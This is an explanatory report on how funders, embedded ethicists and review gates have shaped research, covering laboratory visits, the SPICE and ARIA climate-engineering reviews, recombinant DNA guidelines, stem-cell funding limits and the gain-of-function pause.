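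- A British researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He moved from the wet part of the cycle, where he had found nothing, to the dry part, where he found a good deal.
- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

The lab coats and the waste disposal are changes in safety practice. The detergent study changed direction, but for a technical reason, and the researcher was still working on the same product. None of these laboratories gave up a project because of its likely effects on society.

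STIR eventually grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. Fisher's final report to the National Science Foundation, reproduced by Grantome, a database of research grants, says that 66 per cent of them recorded practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. The visitors had been free to decide how much they used the sheet. Converted from percentages into numbers of studies, the results were:

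| Use of the sheet to structure the conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

### Did the visits cause the changes?

The pattern in the table is too strong to be luck, but it has other possible explanations. Visitors probably found it easier to use the sheet in laboratories that welcomed them, and those laboratories may also have been more willing to change. A visitor who used the sheet to record every decision and its alternatives would also notice small changes that another visitor would miss. Fisher reports only that the changes "correlated" with the conversations.

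STIR did not compare these laboratories with others that had no visitor. Schuurbiers's four "controls" were colleagues from the same research groups as his four main participants, and he interviewed them only at the beginning and end. They could have picked up ideas from his presence, and four people are too few to show much.

Some of the changes might well have happened anyway. The Colorado engineer's experiment with ferrocene had failed, which was reason enough to try another catalyst. Fisher's count also includes changes that had more to do with efficiency than with responsibility. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, which any laboratory could have done by reviewing its procedures.

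The changes involving lab coats and nanomaterial waste are better evidence, because neither helped the research and both came soon after a conversation about the same subject. One researcher said that Schuurbiers's presentation was a reminder of earlier safety habits. Visits probably sometimes cause small improvements in safety, but this evidence does not show that they do so in two thirds of laboratories. The improvements may also fade. A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought they lasted only if they were related to what motivated the student's own research.

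The results of these studies also depend on how much the researchers still have to decide. A visitor who joined the Silver Santé Study, a clinical trial, halfway through saw relatively few changes, perhaps because the later stages of a trial leave little room for them. Results may also differ in companies. Most earlier attempts had been in universities, so Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) tried the method in the biotechnology industry.

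The newest evidence has the same weaknesses as earlier studies. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes using the twelve-week method with five early-career researchers in a large German project, one of whom dropped out for lack of time. The other four mostly changed how they talked about their work. One, for example, came to see the general public as having a stake in it. Two made more practical changes. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and the other redistributed project money within a research group.

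Another of the four researchers at first thought public events took time away from the laboratory, but in the twelfth week promised to take part in the institute's open day. The study presents this as a step from reflection to action. But by then the researcher had also received "very nice reflections from the public", which could have prompted the promise without any visitor. After weeks of questions about society, participants may also have known what answers the interviewer hoped for.

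A funder could settle much of this cheaply. It could invite 60 laboratories to host a visitor and choose 30 at random to go first. After those visits, an inspector who did not know which laboratories had gone first could check the safety practices of all 60. At about $27,000 each, the first 30 visits would cost roughly $800,000.

### Three large programmes

STIR sent single visitors into individual laboratories. Governments have also attached ethics programmes to some of their largest research projects, and these programmes had more money and staff than STIR.

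The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003, set the pattern. Its American funders reserved 3 to 5 per cent of their annual genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). This money paid for a field of scholarship on questions such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers, but the scholars mostly worked apart from the scientists. Stavrianakis writes in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* that the designers of STIR thought this model was too "downstream" and "external" to scientific work. The scholars could advise and point out issues, but they had no direct route into laboratory decisions.

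The criticism is fair, although most of the problems the scholars studied came from how genetic information was used, which laboratories could not control. In 2008 Congress restricted that use by passing the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. The research helped inform the debate, but patient groups and many scientists also campaigned for the law, which took more than a decade to pass, so it is hard to say how much the fund contributed.

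The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, had its own division for ethics and society. The division's staff held public consultations, studied possible future uses of brain research and gave scientists a way to register ethical concerns. In 2018 the division published an opinion on military and security uses. The project's managers could act on its advice, and the European Commission could enforce legal requirements on matters such as consent, animal experiments and personal data. The clearest results were new procedures, and it is much harder to identify an experiment that scientists dropped or redesigned because of the division's advice.

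The project did change course in its early years, but under pressure from other scientists. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scientific plan and threatening to boycott it. After mediation, the project reorganised its leadership and broadened its research. The signatories could damage the project's reputation and withhold their cooperation, which its own ethicists could not easily do.

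The third programme ended in open conflict. SynBERC was an American centre for synthetic biology, which aims to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. Its successor, EBRC (2019), says that the National Science Foundation funded SynBERC for ten years from 2006. The foundation required the centre to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work, and the centre made this one of its four main lines of research, called Human Practices. SynBERC's *Human Practice* page lists Kenneth Oye of MIT as responsible for ownership and risk, and Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, as responsible for ethics.

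In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that ethicists and biologists faced shared problems, and that real collaboration required more than observation and advice. But in March 2010 the National Science Foundation complained that some of the centre's work on security and risk seemed "primarily observational", and called for a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer and the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow, who resigned from the centre in July 2011.

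Both sides gave their accounts to The New York Times, whose article is available as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a copy on the website of the campaign group GMWatch. Rabinow said the scientists had largely ignored his practical proposals for improving security and preparedness, and he called their attitude "profoundly irresponsible". Jay Keasling, the director, replied that Rabinow had failed to communicate his plans or carry them out. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a usable handbook, and that the biologists had waited for him to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm.

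The article does not show who was right, but both accounts imply that nobody had a clear duty to carry out the security proposals. Lack of money was probably not the main problem. Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3 per cent of the centre's $23.3 million grant and similar to the share the genome project set aside for ethics.

The centre later gave the work a more practical purpose. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* (Palmer and Endy, 2013) describes it as helping to evaluate and guide "best practices and policies". EBRC, the centre's successor, says the group went on to develop leading examples of responsible research in areas such as biosafety and environmental regulation, but this is EBRC's own description.

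| Programme | Who could act on the advice | What demonstrably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Lawmakers and regulators | A new field of research, which informed a later law against discrimination |
| Human Brain Project | The project's managers and the European Commission | Procedures for raising and handling ethical concerns |
| SynBERC | The centre's directors and the National Science Foundation | The leadership and purpose of the ethics work itself |

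### Legitimacy without power

Critics worry that programmes like these make research look responsible without giving anyone the power to change it. Stavrianakis had experience of both kinds of programme, having taken part in STIR and resigned from SynBERC along with Rabinow. When he asked a scientist at a laboratory in Basel whether his work needed any justification beyond being fun, the scientist said, "I don't need any justification," and left the table.

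Stavrianakis argues that STIR turned the anthropologist into a tool for prompting scientists to think about their work, while the scientists kept their own standards for which questions mattered. The anthropologist could not raise a problem and insist on discussing it. He also recalls Fisher saying that one of the project's goals was to "give the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down. That goal makes it hard for a participating social scientist to suggest stopping the research.

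Fisher replies that scientists have a great deal of autonomy and that earlier attempts to control them from outside were ineffective. Some researchers were wary of STIR because they expected the visitors to impose unhelpful ideas about ethics, and they might not have let in anyone with the power to impose them. Fisher and Guston add that conversations can reveal gaps in policy even when they change nothing in the laboratory. The group that could not decide whether its nanomaterials were hazardous waste had found a question for regulators. Schuurbiers accepts part of the criticism and says that laboratory visits would work better alongside changes in institutions and policy.

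This defends the method well as a way to improve safety, because researchers can decide for themselves to wear a lab coat or ask about waste. It is less convincing as a defence of the method as a way to change the direction of research. All of Schuurbiers's participants were doctoral students, who seldom have much say over their laboratory's purpose. Those who do, such as laboratory directors, funders and industrial partners, would have to take part as well to change it.

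The charge that ethicists lend legitimacy to research programmes is harder to test, and SynBERC is partly a counterexample. Rabinow's years at the centre gave weight to his public criticism of it, so ethicists can also weaken a programme's legitimacy. But he made that criticism after losing his leadership role and resigning, and nothing in the article indicates that it led the scientists to adopt his proposals. Outside assessors now working inside AI companies could face the same difficulty if nobody has to act on their findings.

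Placing advisers close to the people who distribute money is one way to give them more influence. In *Implementing responsible innovation*, Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024) studied a British research hub that funds its own smaller projects. Applicants must describe the ethical and social challenges of their proposals and how they will deal with them. After interviewing researchers across the hub and working with two projects, the team concluded that bodies of this size, between a single project and a whole university, can have a crucial influence on how researchers understand and practise responsible innovation.

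The conclusion is plausible, since the leaders of a hub know its projects better than a national funder does and have more money to offer than a visiting ethicist. But Stahl and his colleagues belonged to the hub and say they were not detached observers and wanted to strengthen responsible innovation there. Both project teams had volunteered, and their funding rules already required them to think about responsibility. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a hub could influence researchers who would rather not take part.

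## Review points before an experiment: the case of climate engineering

A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, while a visiting ethicist can only try to persuade researchers. The funder can do this at a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before its next step. Manufacturers have long used stage gates to drop weak products before spending too much on them. In 2011 the British engineering research council used one to decide whether a trial in climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counteract global warming, should go ahead.

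The most disputed methods, known as solar radiation modification, would reflect a little more sunlight back into space. Aircraft or balloons could spread fine particles in the stratosphere, which begins about 15 kilometres up, imitating a large volcanic eruption. *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (Owen, 2014) puts the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo at about half a degree over several months. Ships could also spray seawater into low clouds to make them brighter. These methods leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so if people suddenly stopped using them, temperatures could rise five to ten times as fast as under gradual warming.

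Releasing a few litres of water or grams of dust can do little harm, but full-scale climate engineering could change the weather for everyone. A review limited to the physical safety of each experiment would therefore approve most early ones without considering what people fear about the technology.

### The parts of a stage gate

The table compares two British review points. One is the council's, for a project called SPICE, and the main source for it is Macnaghten's *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023). The other belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, which describes it in *Programme oversight + governance*.

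| | SPICE, 2011 | ARIA's climate programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the team submits | Answers to the panel's criteria | A plan, evidence of talks with local people, and independent environmental and legal assessments |
| Criteria | Safety, legality, clear communication of the purpose, thought about future uses, and ways to learn the public's views | Scientific value, low risk, involvement of local people, and effects on society |
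| Who advises | An aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists | A committee of eight outside experts |
| Who decides | The research council | ARIA's chief executive |
| If the answer is no | The trial waits while the rest of the project continues | The team revises its plan and tries again, or ARIA withholds the money for the trial |

A review point has an advantage over a condition in a grant application, because reviewers examine a specific experiment shortly before it happens and the team has to answer their objections. But it covers only work that the funder pays for. Its effect is also hard to measure by counting refusals, since a team that expects a tough review may redesign its experiment or never propose it.

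### A balloon that never flew

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, ran from 2010 to 2013 with money from three British research councils. Its scientists looked for the best particle and modelled the effects on the climate. Its engineers studied whether a tethered balloon could deliver the particles. They planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above eastern England, pump water up a hose and spray it into the air. Data from the flight would have gone into computer models of a full-scale system 20 kilometres up. The flight would have been Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology.

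The project had already passed an ethical review, and the risk from the water was negligible. The council still made the flight conditional on a stage-gate review, which Owen and Macnaghten helped to run. In June 2011 the review panel passed the trial on safety and legality. It gave a "pass pending" on the other three criteria, meaning the team had more work to do on explaining the project's purpose, on possible future uses and on public views. In September the council postponed the flight so that the team could do this work.

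In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, announced that the team had cancelled the flight, mainly for two reasons. He said there were no agreed rules for climate engineering, and that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology before SPICE began, which created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

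The panel's review delayed the trial, which was safe, legal and funded. Without the panel, the team would probably have flown the balloon in the autumn of 2011. But the council never refused permission, and the team could have supplied the missing answers.

Campaigners probably mattered less than they seemed to at the time. In late September 2011, around the time of the postponement, the technology watchdog ETC Group published a letter from more than 50 organisations demanding that the government cancel the trial, but the panel had reached its verdict three months earlier. The letter did show that the trial would be controversial whenever it took place, which must have made it harder to revive.

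The patent application was a separate problem that the gate was not designed to detect. None of the five criteria covered who would own or profit from the technology, although in 2004 Wilsdon and Willis had recommended asking about ownership.

Owen notes that no regulations dealt specifically with solar radiation modification, and that a 2010 agreement against large-scale climate engineering, under the UN's biodiversity convention, was not legally binding. But this lack of binding rules already existed when the councils funded SPICE, so it cannot by itself explain why the team cancelled the flight two years later. The panel's questions about future uses may have made it harder to ignore. Delay also reduced the value of the flight, because the project was about to end and could have made little use of the data.

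The gate therefore probably stopped the trial indirectly, by delaying it long enough for other problems to emerge. This is a larger effect than the paragraphs in grant applications seem to have had. But it was limited to one experiment, and the scientists went on studying the same technology by other means.

### What people objected to

Nick Pidgeon and his colleagues at Cardiff University discussed the balloon trial with members of the public in workshops. Almost all the participants were willing to let the trial go ahead as research, but very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere to deal with climate change.

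Macnaghten reports similar unease from seven discussion groups in December 2012. People expected side effects the models would not predict, and thought the method treated a symptom of climate change rather than its cause. Some worried that powerful countries would control it. One woman was happy with spraying water at one or two kilometres, which she called "great, all research", but thought nobody would know the effects of the real thing until somebody tried it.

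Her point is a problem for any review of a single trial. If the effects appear only at full scale, a series of safe, properly approved experiments could lead to a decision that no reviewer considered. Macnaghten concluded that funders cannot easily separate the governance of research from questions about its eventual use. He also asked what right a national funding body has to decide such matters without a global agreement.

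The underlying disagreement is about whether researching these methods makes their use more likely. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for governments to stop funding work on solar geoengineering, another name for the same methods. Symes (2026) takes the opposite view in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, arguing that current policies will lead to at least 2.8 degrees of warming and that, without good evidence, somebody might use these methods with little public scrutiny. Symes directs ARIA's programme, so he has an interest in the answer, but the later history of private companies gives his argument some support.

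### ARIA's committee and its limits

ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling programme has a budget of £56.8 million. In spring 2025 the agency announced 22 projects, five of which include an outdoor experiment. Several people from the SPICE years are involved. Watson now leads a project that flies drones through volcanic plumes, and Jack Stilgoe, one of the three academics who proposed the four dimensions of responsible innovation, sits on the oversight committee.

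The committee can recommend that ARIA approve an experiment, ask for improvements or refuse funding. The chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament, makes the decision. Before an experiment begins, ARIA must publish the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply, and explain any disagreement. Committee members may also criticise the decision publicly while still in post, which makes it politically harder to overrule them. At SynBERC, by contrast, Rabinow made his criticisms public only after he had lost his post.

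ARIA has also dealt with the problem that the SPICE panel missed. Every funded team has signed a binding pledge to publish its experimental data and let anyone use its patents for research without paying.

The rules may have influenced the experiments before the committee saw them. ARIA requires that the effects of an outdoor experiment disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Particles released in the stratosphere can stay there for a year or more, so a release would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The programme's one stratospheric experiment will expose a few milligrams of mineral dust in a container and bring all of it back, so it cannot show how a cloud of particles spreads. Harvard University's SCoPEx project, by contrast, had planned to release a small quantity of particles. ARIA's rule probably contributed to the difference, though the British team might have avoided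 a release anyway after seeing the opposition to Harvard's project.

### Thickening sea ice in the Arctic

The committee's first case was a project to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it in winter, when the water quickly freezes. The University of Cambridge leads the project, and two organisations, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, planned trials near the Inuit communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq in northern Canada.

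On 9 December 2025 the Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval, with conditions. It accepted that the trials were small, but pointed out that Real Ice's stated mission was to "prove and scale" its methods. Because larger-scale work could affect Inuit people elsewhere, the committee wanted ARIA to approach the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represent Inuit more widely. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, answered nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025).

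| What the committee recommended | What Gur decided |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the trials comply with the law and with Indigenous rights | Ordered an independent assessment, and a review of the trials if they fell short |
| Make a "best effort" to obtain the consent of the two Inuit bodies | Ordered "very best efforts" to consult them before the start, and treated their consent as something to build over time |
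| Consider postponing the trials if the bodies had not consented by the start | Did not mention postponement |
| Have the teams write down how they obtain consent, handle dissent and credit local people, and share this before the start | Made it a condition |

Gur accepted most of the advice but softened the part that could have stopped the trials, because he was satisfied that the two communities where the work would take place had already given their free, prior and informed consent. The committee itself had said only that ARIA "could consider" postponing.

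The trials began on schedule in January 2026. The team planned to start on a tenth of a square kilometre of ice and expand to as much as one square kilometre if the communities supported it. By September the team had finished its first year of testing. Neither Symes's progress report in April nor ARIA's September account of the programme mentions any consultation with the two wider Inuit bodies.

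The review seems to have changed how the teams and ARIA were expected to deal with Inuit people. It added duties to keep records, explain how a community could withdraw its consent and contact organisations that the teams had approached only informally. Neither letter included a request to change the pumps, the area of ice or the scientific question. The trials would very probably have gone ahead without the committee, because Real Ice had already run field experiments at Cambridge Bay and the teams had been through the local permitting process.

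The new duties could still matter if a community wanted the work to stop, because the team would have a written procedure to follow. But the committee sent its letter only about three weeks before the trials began, which left very little time for anything more ambitious, such as winning the consent of two large organisations. Under ARIA's current process, an independent legal assessment comes before the committee's review, whereas in this case Gur ordered one as he approved the money.

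### Where the outdoor experiments stand

According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, only the sea-ice project had run an outdoor experiment with the agency's money as of September 2026.

| Experiment | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pump seawater onto the ice | First year of testing finished |
| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Spray seawater into clouds from ships | No ARIA-funded trial yet; more work planned for coming years |
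| BrightSpark, UK | Give an electric charge to droplets in a patch of fog | Three possible sites; equipment tests in winter 2026–27, and the experiment a year later if approved |
| REFLECT, UK | Spray seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | Not before 2028, and dependent on further funding |
| Mineral dust, UK or abroad | Expose dust in the stratosphere without releasing it | Technical design and search for a site |

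The Australian work is much older than ARIA's programme. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* dates the first tests over the reef to 2016. The Australian teams therefore started with sites and local contacts that the British teams still lack.

Two of the plans have changed. SRM360, an information service on sunlight reflection, shows the mineral dust hanging from a balloon in *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, but the team now intends to use a solar-powered glider. In August 2026 ARIA described BrightSpark's planned patch of fog as roughly the size of a football field, and by September it had shrunk to the size of a tennis court. ARIA gives no reason for the change. The team had by then started talking to people near its possible sites, so the smaller area could be a response to them, but it could equally be an engineering decision.

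Elsewhere, local opposition has stopped more experiments than formal review has. Harvard's SCoPEx team planned a 2021 test flight in northern Sweden that would release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, objected, and the project's advisory committee then recommended a delay. Harvard abandoned SCoPEx in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, ended a University of Washington test of a saltwater sprayer on a retired aircraft carrier. The university had started the test without the kind of public consultation that ARIA now requires.

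### Companies outside the gate

None of these reviews applies to a company that uses its own money. The largest such company is Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023. It has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round announced in October 2025 and led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). That total is about as much as ARIA is spending on all 22 of its projects. Stardust is developing its own reflective particles, along with systems to spread and track them from aircraft, and wants governments as customers. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek a regulatory framework and possible American contracts.

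Stardust's outdoor work shows how little outsiders can find out without a review point. SRM360's *Stardust* cites a Politico report that the company told potential investors in 2023 about low-altitude outdoor particle tests it had already carried out but not made public. The company told SRM360 that these tests were checks of measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, and did not count as experiments in solar radiation modification.

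Accounts of Stardust's later plans conflict. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025), a newsletter, reported that the company would release particles from aircraft at an altitude of 18 kilometres as soon as April 2026. SRM360 describes a contained test in which a modified jet would draw in stratospheric air and release no particles. It adds that, according to later reporting, the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. An ARIA team would have had to publish its plan and an independent assessment of it before starting.

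Stardust has become more open. In May 2026 it disclosed that its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate, and posted technical papers. It has also published a voluntary safety code. According to Particle.news' *Stardust Publishes Voluntary Safety Code for Solar Geoengineering*, the code calls for safe materials and precise monitoring and leaves any decision on use to national governments. In December, Kushnir (2026) and three co-authors, including Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools governments would need to decide.

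Public programmes may have encouraged this by setting an example of openness, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Stardust also had commercial reasons to be open, since a government is unlikely to buy a secret substance to spread over its own territory, and campaigners and journalists had put pressure on the company. The most important difference between the code and ARIA's rules is that the code gives no outside body the power to refuse an experiment or withhold its funding. There is clearer evidence that the private sector influenced public programmes, because ARIA cites the arrival of venture capital and private companies as a reason for having a public programme.

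Stardust is not a proven case of displacement. Nothing indicates that its founders applied for public money and went to investors because a review panel turned them down. Economists studying stem-cell research, by contrast, could look for work that moved after a specific restriction. Investors might have backed Stardust even if SPICE had flown its balloon. Still, because private funding has grown, review points like ARIA's cover a smaller share of the field than they would have in 2011.

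Make Sunsets, a small American company, is a better example of displacement, although the restriction came from a government rather than a funder's gate. The company releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for the launches. Its first launches were in Mexico, where the government then announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Within weeks the company was launching balloons in Nevada.

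Laws can reach companies that grant conditions cannot, and Poulin records bans in Tennessee and Florida. But a company can still operate in a state or country without a ban, and ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who will decide whether to use these methods. Make Sunsets may stop simply because it runs out of money. Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* reported in December 2026 that the company had enough cash left for 13 months.

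## Safety rules and bans attached to public money

ARIA's committee judges one experiment at a time. A funder can cover much more research by attaching a safety rule to all the money it gives an institution. If a university breaks the rule in one laboratory, it then puts its other laboratories' grants at risk. A government can also ban public funding for a type of research while keeping the research itself legal.

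The threat of losing grants can affect research that uses no public money. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal grants, and one of its biologists wants to run a $500,000 project for a private donor. If ignoring the safety rule carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a year's grants, the university has good reason to supervise the biologist, because its expected loss is $3 million, six times the value of the project.

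The United States has attached safety rules or bans to public funding for research on recombinant DNA, embryonic stem cells and dangerous pathogens. Biologists helped write the rules on recombinant DNA and mostly followed them. Many stem-cell researchers disagreed with the limits on their field and looked for other funding. Pathogen researchers are still divided over the rules on their work.

### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

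In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying this "recombinant" DNA, especially if it included genes from tumour viruses, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

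They agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines:

- Four levels of physical containment ran from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks.
- Three levels of biological containment relied on host bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
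- Each institution had to set up a committee to check its own laboratories.
- Researchers could not do a few kinds of experiment at all.

Institutions that receive NIH grants must follow the guidelines throughout the institution, even in experiments that NIH does not fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

Safety practice changed within a few years. Universities built containment rooms and created new committees, and biologists waited for NIH to certify the weakened bacteria and the carrier molecules that moved genes into them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. The public learned of this from the journal *Science*, suggesting that NIH was not watching very closely.

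The guidelines had a smaller effect on research direction. Work on genes from tumour viruses slowed for several years. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team took its experiment to a high-containment military laboratory in England in 1978 because the rules for copying human genes were so strict. The Californian company Genentech assembled its insulin genes chemically, a method that faced much lighter restrictions, and announced its success that September. The rules may have helped the chemical method win, although Genentech had already used it to make a simpler hormone, and all the teams were still trying to make the same product.

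NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Tests had shown that viral DNA copied in bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself, and years of work had produced no known outbreak. The tests suggest that most experiments had posed little danger to begin with, so the good safety record does not show that the rules prevented accidents.

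It is also unclear how much the threat of losing grants mattered. Biologists seem to have kept to the voluntary pause of 1974, though no grant depended on it. They probably followed the guidelines largely because respected colleagues had proposed them and the delay was bearable. The grant conditions had more effect on the local committees, which few universities would have set up and paid for without being required to.

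NIH sometimes took money away. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division. But the university kept its grants, and the heavier penalty of cutting off a whole institution's funding has worked mainly as a threat.

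The guidelines did not bind companies, and bills in Congress to extend them to industry failed in 1977 and 1978. NIH then invited firms to register their own safety committees and submit their plans voluntarily. Leading firms took part, including Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly, which wanted to grow modified bacteria in larger volumes than the guidelines normally allowed. They had commercial reasons to take part, since Congress might have passed a harsher law if they had refused, and they would later need government approval to sell their drugs. Some cities made the guidelines compulsory for everyone, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1977.

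Compliance also became easier just as the industry was growing, because NIH was relaxing the rules. NIH could not punish a firm that had no grants, so the evidence of compliance consists largely of what firms chose to submit. The case shows that companies may comply with a public funder's rule when it is easy to follow and they expect a law if they don't, but it is not evidence of how they would have responded to a lasting, burdensome rule.

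The committees have lasted for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and has fewer requirements for low-risk work. Compliance would remain a condition of funding, according to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026). Institutions would also have to give a written assurance every four years and publish the names of their committee members.

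### Limits on money for stem-cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them normally destroys an embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. He used money from the company Geron because federal law barred public funding for research that destroyed embryos. Laboratories can keep growing cells from an original sample, and the resulting populations are called cell lines. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal agencies could fund research on existing lines but not on new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund research on new lines.

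Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect with difference-in-differences, using an unaffected field for comparison. To measure how much research built on 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy, they counted the later papers that cited them, up to 2007. They separated American from foreign authors.

The comparison group was 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew quickly after American breakthroughs in 1998, and scientists thought them about equally important. Before 2001, American authors wrote a similar share of the follow-on papers in each. The two fields' methods were too different for laboratories to move easily between them.

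In the years after the policy, American research on human embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 per cent below the level that this comparison predicted. The shortfall varied:

| Period or group | Estimated American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| Top 25 US universities, average | 33% |
| Other US institutions, average | 46% |

The drop in 2001 came too early for the August policy to explain it, because a project typically takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. They accept that uncertainty may also have discouraged research in later years. The estimates therefore measure the effect of an unfriendly political climate as well as the funding limits.

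The results also depend on the comparison group. Comparing the stem-cell papers with papers printed next to them in the same journals gave results similar to the comparison with RNA interference. But a comparison with research on animal and adult stem cells showed a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because many laboratories worked on several kinds of stem cell, so the policy could have affected research on all of them. They are probably right, but the weaker result is a reason not to treat the estimate of 35 to 40 per cent as exact.

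By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, which had about $50 million in donor support two years later. A Harvard team led by Douglas Melton had already created 17 new cell lines with private money. Researchers who also had federal grants had to keep federally and privately funded work physically separate, sometimes in duplicate laboratories, which only rich institutions could afford. State governments contributed little at first. New Jersey was the first to award research grants, in December 2005.

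American scientists could also get around the limits by working with partners in less restrictive countries, who could handle the new cell lines. The number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that. The number with only American authors fell much further.

The funding limits held back American research substantially for about three years, until scientists with rich universities or foreign partners found ways to continue. Furman and colleagues expected this kind of response to be strongest where a field is exciting, other money is available and scientists disagree with the reason for the rule, all of which applied here. The limits had a more lasting effect on who did the research than on how much of it Americans did.

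The study cannot show how much research was lost worldwide, because projects that moved abroad widen the gap between American and foreign output without reducing the total. Worldwide research on human embryonic stem cells did not change significantly relative to research on RNA interference, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether projects moved or never happened.

Bush's policy achieved his aim of keeping taxpayers from paying for the destruction of more embryos. It was less successful at reducing the number of embryos destroyed, because private donors paid for new stem cell lines. Safety rules have to reduce risk in privately funded laboratories as well as publicly funded ones, because a virus that escapes from either is equally dangerous.

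### The pause on dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it carries little risk, but a small part makes a virus more contagious or deadlier, usually to learn which natural changes could cause a pandemic. Two NIH-funded studies of bird flu started a public dispute about such work in 2011. Accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax, made the dispute more urgent.

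In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for research that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. NIH later exempted at least seven of the 18 projects. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government also asked scientists to stop such work voluntarily, regardless of who funded it.

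ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the US health department's preparedness office, describes two bird-flu projects that had to spend their grant money on other experiments because of the pause.

The new scrutiny also affected work that was not especially dangerous. For *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the science magazine Undark interviewed virologists who had lost time to it. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Seema Lakdawala, who was at NIH during the alarm of 2014, worked less with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in Pittsburgh. In 2017 her university's biosafety officers brought in the police to confiscate weakened flu viruses. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous.

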